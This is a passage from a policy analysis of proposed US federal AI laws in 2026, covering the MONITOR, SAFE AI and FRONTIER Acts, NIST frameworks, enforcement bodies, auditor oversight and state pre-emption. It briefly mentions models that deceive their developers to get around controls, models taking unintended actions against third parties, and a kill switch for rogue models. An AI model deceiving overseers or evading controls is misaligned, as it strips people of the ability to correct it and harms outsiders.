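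Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is a licensing bill, so a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under it, the invented developer could not have beaten its rival to market by skipping the test, if the reviewers asked to see the result. Independent verifiers would do the testing under this bill too. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

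The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement, could also require companies to adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

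| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Standards set by the government |
| Who tests the model | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
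| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act has the strictest standard, but most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Jacobs's office mentions civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the power to block a model would matter more to a large developer. If a new model would raise the hypothetical developer's $20 billion revenue by 5%, each month of delay would cost it about $83 million, equal to 83 of the June draft's fines.

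All three proposals concern developers of the most advanced models. The hospital that tolerates leaks in 0.5% of its chatbot's conversations does not build such models, so it could keep setting its own limit. A law against catastrophic hacking would do little about most of the privacy harms that worried GAO's expert panel.

None of these proposals is law. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill to make reviews of AI models mandatory. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy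 and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The bill for federal agencies

The House bill would require federal agencies to follow NIST's AI guidelines, as earlier law did for cybersecurity, but the guidelines would remain voluntary for companies. The bill would have little effect on state law because it governs the federal government's own conduct.

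In January 2024 a bipartisan group that included Ted Lieu, Zach Nunn and Beyer introduced an earlier bill with the same aim, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act. Under it, OMB would have told agencies to build the AI RMF into their use of AI, officials would have drafted matching contract terms for suppliers, and GAO would have studied the results. The bill set no fine, and OMB would have enforced it with the budgetary and managerial pressure it already applies to agencies. It expired a year later.

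A statute of this kind would outlast a change of president more easily than OMB's memoranda do. But the 2024 text would require agencies to "use" the framework, and NIST lets organisations select among its 72 subcategories, so an agency could obey the law by choosing the easy ones. Binding requirements alone did not fix agencies' cybersecurity. Congress could improve on the 2024 text by naming the subcategories that no agency may skip, starting with Map 1.5 on risk tolerance and Manage 1.1 on the decision to proceed.

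### Copying, citing or following NIST's text

Congress can write a framework into law in several ways, some of which go out of date more easily than others. If it copies NIST's words into the statute, only another act of Congress can change them. If it cites a fixed version, such as the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, the requirements are clear, but they stay in force after the text has gone out of date. Federal workplace safety rules, for example, still cite some industry standards from the 1960s.

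Texas chose to follow whatever version is latest. This keeps the law current but lets NIST, and any president who can direct it, change what the law requires without a vote. The current revision of the AI RMF, for instance, could remove Govern 3.2, on human oversight. If Congress did the same, a revision could end a company's duty or impose a new one that nobody in Congress had seen.

Federal agencies mostly cannot follow the latest version of a framework automatically, as Texas did. When an agency cites an outside publication in a regulation, the Office of the Federal Register approves one particular edition, and later editions do not apply until the agency adopts them. Congress has more freedom, but it could sensibly require a similar process. After NIST published a revision, the regulator would propose to adopt it, take public comments and set a date for it to take effect. Agencies' information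 security standards already work roughly this way. The process is slower than automatic updating, but it requires a named official to defend each change.

### Turning a suggestion into a duty

Making the Profile compulsory word for word would fail because it consists of suggestions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) faced this problem in the 1970s, when it adopted an industry standard that said scaffolds "should" have a ladder or other safe access and changed "should" to "shall". In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule because OSHA had turned a recommendation into a command without following the procedure for making a new rule.

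Changing the verb is also easier than defining the duty. Under Action MS-2.10-001, testers try to make a system reveal personal information. To make that a duty, someone has to decide who runs the test, which version of the product they test, how hard they try, how many conversations they hold, and how many leaks are too many.

Suppose a regulator decides that a hospital chatbot may leak in at most 0.1% of test conversations. It could require 3,000 conversations without a single leak. A chatbot exactly at the limit would pass only about 5% of the time, but one that leaked at half the permitted rate would still fail 78% of the time, and its maker would have good reason to complain. A fairer test needs more conversations. With 30,000 conversations and up to 20 leaks allowed, a chatbot at the limit would pass less than 4% of the time, while one that leaked at half that rate would pass about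 92% of the time. Congress should not try to set these numbers itself.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government set such standards. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves more to developers and verifiers, who can adapt faster but may have commercial reasons to be lenient. In a workable division of responsibility, Congress would name the harms and require a numerical limit, the regulator would choose the number after public comment, and NIST would design the measurement.

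A bill's definitions matter as much as its numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that under the June draft AI bill, unlike the California and New York laws, an incident could be reportable even if it harmed nobody. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

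### Who should enforce the rules

Companies give NIST candid help partly because it cannot fine them. When an engineer tells a NIST working group that a filter misses 15% of dangerous requests, the disclosure contributes to science. If NIST also enforced the rules, the company's lawyers would want to approve such disclosures first.

There is still a case for having one agency both write the tests and carry out inspections. The people who write a test know best what it can detect, and AI evaluators are too scarce to staff two agencies well. CAISI began inside NIST, and the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) would have made it a permanent part of Commerce, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Placing CAISI beside NIST, with separate staff and its own power to act, would keep the expertise close without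 making every NIST scientist an inspector.

The Commerce Department itself is a more awkward choice, because it also exists to help American companies sell their products. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety until Congress split it up in 1974. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead put the testing of advanced models in the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day. But the Energy Department also has an interest in AI's success, so an independent commission would better avoid the conflict, though it would take longer to set up.

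Wherever the evaluator is housed, its staffing could determine whether the law works. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would have required a CAISI evaluation before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. If three teams each needed six weeks per model, they could finish about 26 models a year, and any others would be released unreviewed. A company could even time its releases to coincide with its rivals' in the hope that CAISI would be too busy to meet the deadline. Under a strict licensing law, a backlog would instead delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

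Congress could also let NIST investigate serious AI incidents on the same terms as it has investigated building collapses since 2002, and leave penalties to another body. Under those terms, NIST can compel evidence but cannot punish anyone, and people who sue for damages cannot use its reports as evidence.

### Should GAO see developers' records?

Congress would have to give GAO a right to developers' records before GAO could subpoena them. With that right, GAO could have checked the companies' claims that they had fixed their products after its covert test, and could have found out how each developer selects its training data.

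But even then GAO could not order a company to fix a problem. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, because Congress can remove him. GAO would therefore see the records a regulator sees but could only give advice. Companies would fear leaks to members of Congress, some of whom have strong views about particular companies. GAO would also have to hire the same rare specialists that CAISI needs.

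GAO is better used to audit the regulator, and its rights to agency records already allow this in principle. In banking, for example, GAO may audit the federal regulators, which must give it a statistically meaningful sample of their examination reports, and it generally may not disclose information that identifies an open bank. An AI law could use the same terms. GAO would then see a sample of model evaluations and could check whether evaluators missed problems, softened findings under pressure or approved models to meet a deadline.

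A narrow exception would still help. Congress could let GAO repeat covert tests at fixed intervals and require developers to explain afterwards, in confidence, which safeguards failed. GAO would then learn why a safeguard had failed and whether later versions were better.

### An oversight board for AI auditors

Two of the three frontier bills rely on private verifiers, who may go easy on the companies that pay them. Congress dealt with the same problem in accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

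The board supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. A firm must register with it and follow its auditing standards. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years, and read the working papers from some of their audits. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Fees on listed companies provide most of the board's money, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but the act that created the board stopped auditors from selling those clients most consulting services.

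A similar board for AI would license verifiers, review a sample of their evaluations and rerun some of the tests. That would supply most of what the accord's audits lack, including minimum qualifications for auditors and outside review of their work. Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further, proposing a body that would handle both accreditation and funding. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors supports including funding in the body's role.

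Some evidence suggests that inspections work in accounting. Several foreign governments long refused to let the board inspect audit firms on their territory, so researchers could compare those firms with foreign firms that were open to inspection. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak controls. But inspection has not made auditing reliable. In 46% of the audits that inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately choose risky ones.

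The comparison is imperfect. Accountants had agreed rules for measuring profit long before 2002, and the board only checks whether auditors applied them. The standards an AI board would need for inspecting audits do not yet exist, so it would have to write them or wait for somebody who can. Financial errors also tend to surface when a company runs out of money, so outsiders eventually learn which audits were bad. But if a verifier wrongly approves a model and nobody happens to misuse it, the mistake may never be discovered.

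The market is also smaller, since only a handful of frontier developers need auditors, compared with thousands of listed companies. A financial audit covers a finished year, whereas a developer may change its model the week after the evaluation. An AI board would therefore need to inspect more than once a year and have the power to reopen an approval.

Such a board can also lose political support. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the accounting board and hand its work to the SEC, though that provision did not become law.

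### Objections to binding rules

Critics say that rules on AI go out of date before they take effect, which is mainly a reason to keep tests out of the statute. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait supports their concern. A test written today for chatbots would miss much of what can go wrong with an agent that sends emails. A regulator that can revise a threshold within months and an emergency power that starts at once would address most of the problem. The remaining worry is that regulators are slow even when the law lets them act quickly, as the unfinished definition of a cyber incident shows.

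The cost to small firms is easier to limit. Besides the FRONTIER Act's test based on research spending, the June draft covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Congress made a similar adjustment in 2010, when it permanently excused smaller listed companies from one of the costliest audits under Sarbanes-Oxley. But size is an imperfect guide to danger, because a small firm could download a powerful open model, remove its safeguards and stay below every threshold. Rules for the original developer would have to address that risk before the model is released.

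Compelled speech is a serious legal problem because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly lenient towards rules that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

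A duty to report that a chatbot leaked personal data in 12 of 10,000 conversations looks much more like the first case, while a duty to publish the company's view of what counts as misinformation looks like the second. Congress can lower the risk by asking for measurements and by having companies send sensitive material to a regulator instead of publishing it. The Profile's information integrity risks would be the hardest to turn into mandatory reports.

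Some lawyers would also object that Congress is delegating its own power. Under a doctrine from 1928, a statute that delegates decisions to an agency must give it an "intelligible principle" to follow. A law that names the harms and the factors to weigh should meet that standard, but a bare instruction to make AI safe might not. Delegating to private verifiers needs more care. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculated the figures, in part because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. By that reasoning, verifiers may test models and give advice, but a public official should decide whether to block a model.

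The last objection is that companies will stop helping NIST if its frameworks can later bind them. They would probably keep participating, because a company that stays away from binding standards leaves its rivals to write them. The greater risk is that they would be less candid. A developer might send lawyers instead of engineers, or argue for tests that its own model already passes. Congress could reduce this risk by barring enforcers from using what companies tell NIST in working groups, and by requiring NIST to publish who asked for which change. Companies might still be less candid, and it is hard to predict by how much.

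### The dispute over state laws

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. It can set a minimum standard (a floor) that states may exceed, or a maximum (a ceiling) that they may not. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

A year and a half earlier, the ceiling had looked more likely. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to replace many of them.

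The June 2026 draft offered three years of pre-emption of state laws in exchange for new federal duties, a compromise that pleased few people. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the draft but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

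The July bill moved in that direction. It barred only new state laws on frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower text in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the pre-emption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The objection about whistleblowers deserves attention, given how the skipped test came to light. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws.

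Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national approach in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who sponsored the July bill with them, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". Developers sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say. Conflicting deadlines and definitions would also cost money without making anyone safer.

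On frontier safety, though, the patchwork of state laws is still small, and New York's law already resembles California's. The case for a federal ceiling also depends on the federal rule beneath it. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding safety standards, so a ceiling over it could leave the public with less protection than it has now. Much less protection would be lost with a ceiling over the SAFE AI Act's government-set standards. A less drastic way to reduce duplication is to let one report satisfy several governments, which California's law already allows for with incident reports.

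### Positions after the 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. They still need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster.

Trump's position is unclear. He still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later he signed an accord acknowledging that its measures may one day become law. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect write the administration's current approach into statute. That seems to overstate the similarity, because the president's June order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. A voluntary review may feel like a licence to companies that find it hard to refuse, but no court would enforce it.

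Republicans in Congress are divided. Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act and says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, has said he supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Hawley joined Blumenthal in pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has long wanted federal rules that would restrict the states.

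Democrats have moved towards protecting stronger state laws, but they disagree about how much power to give a regulator. Schiff wants licences, while Trahan's revised bill sets no binding safety standard. Before the election, some feared that Republicans would push through a weaker bill in the final weeks of the old Congress. One possibility was a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly writing, although it seemed far from agreement.

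Companies are also writing bills. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

If Trump agrees to sign a strong bill, he may well ask for pre-emption of state law in return. Trahan accepted three years of pre-emption in such a deal in June, when Democrats were in the minority, but they will be less willing to accept it now that they are about to control both chambers.
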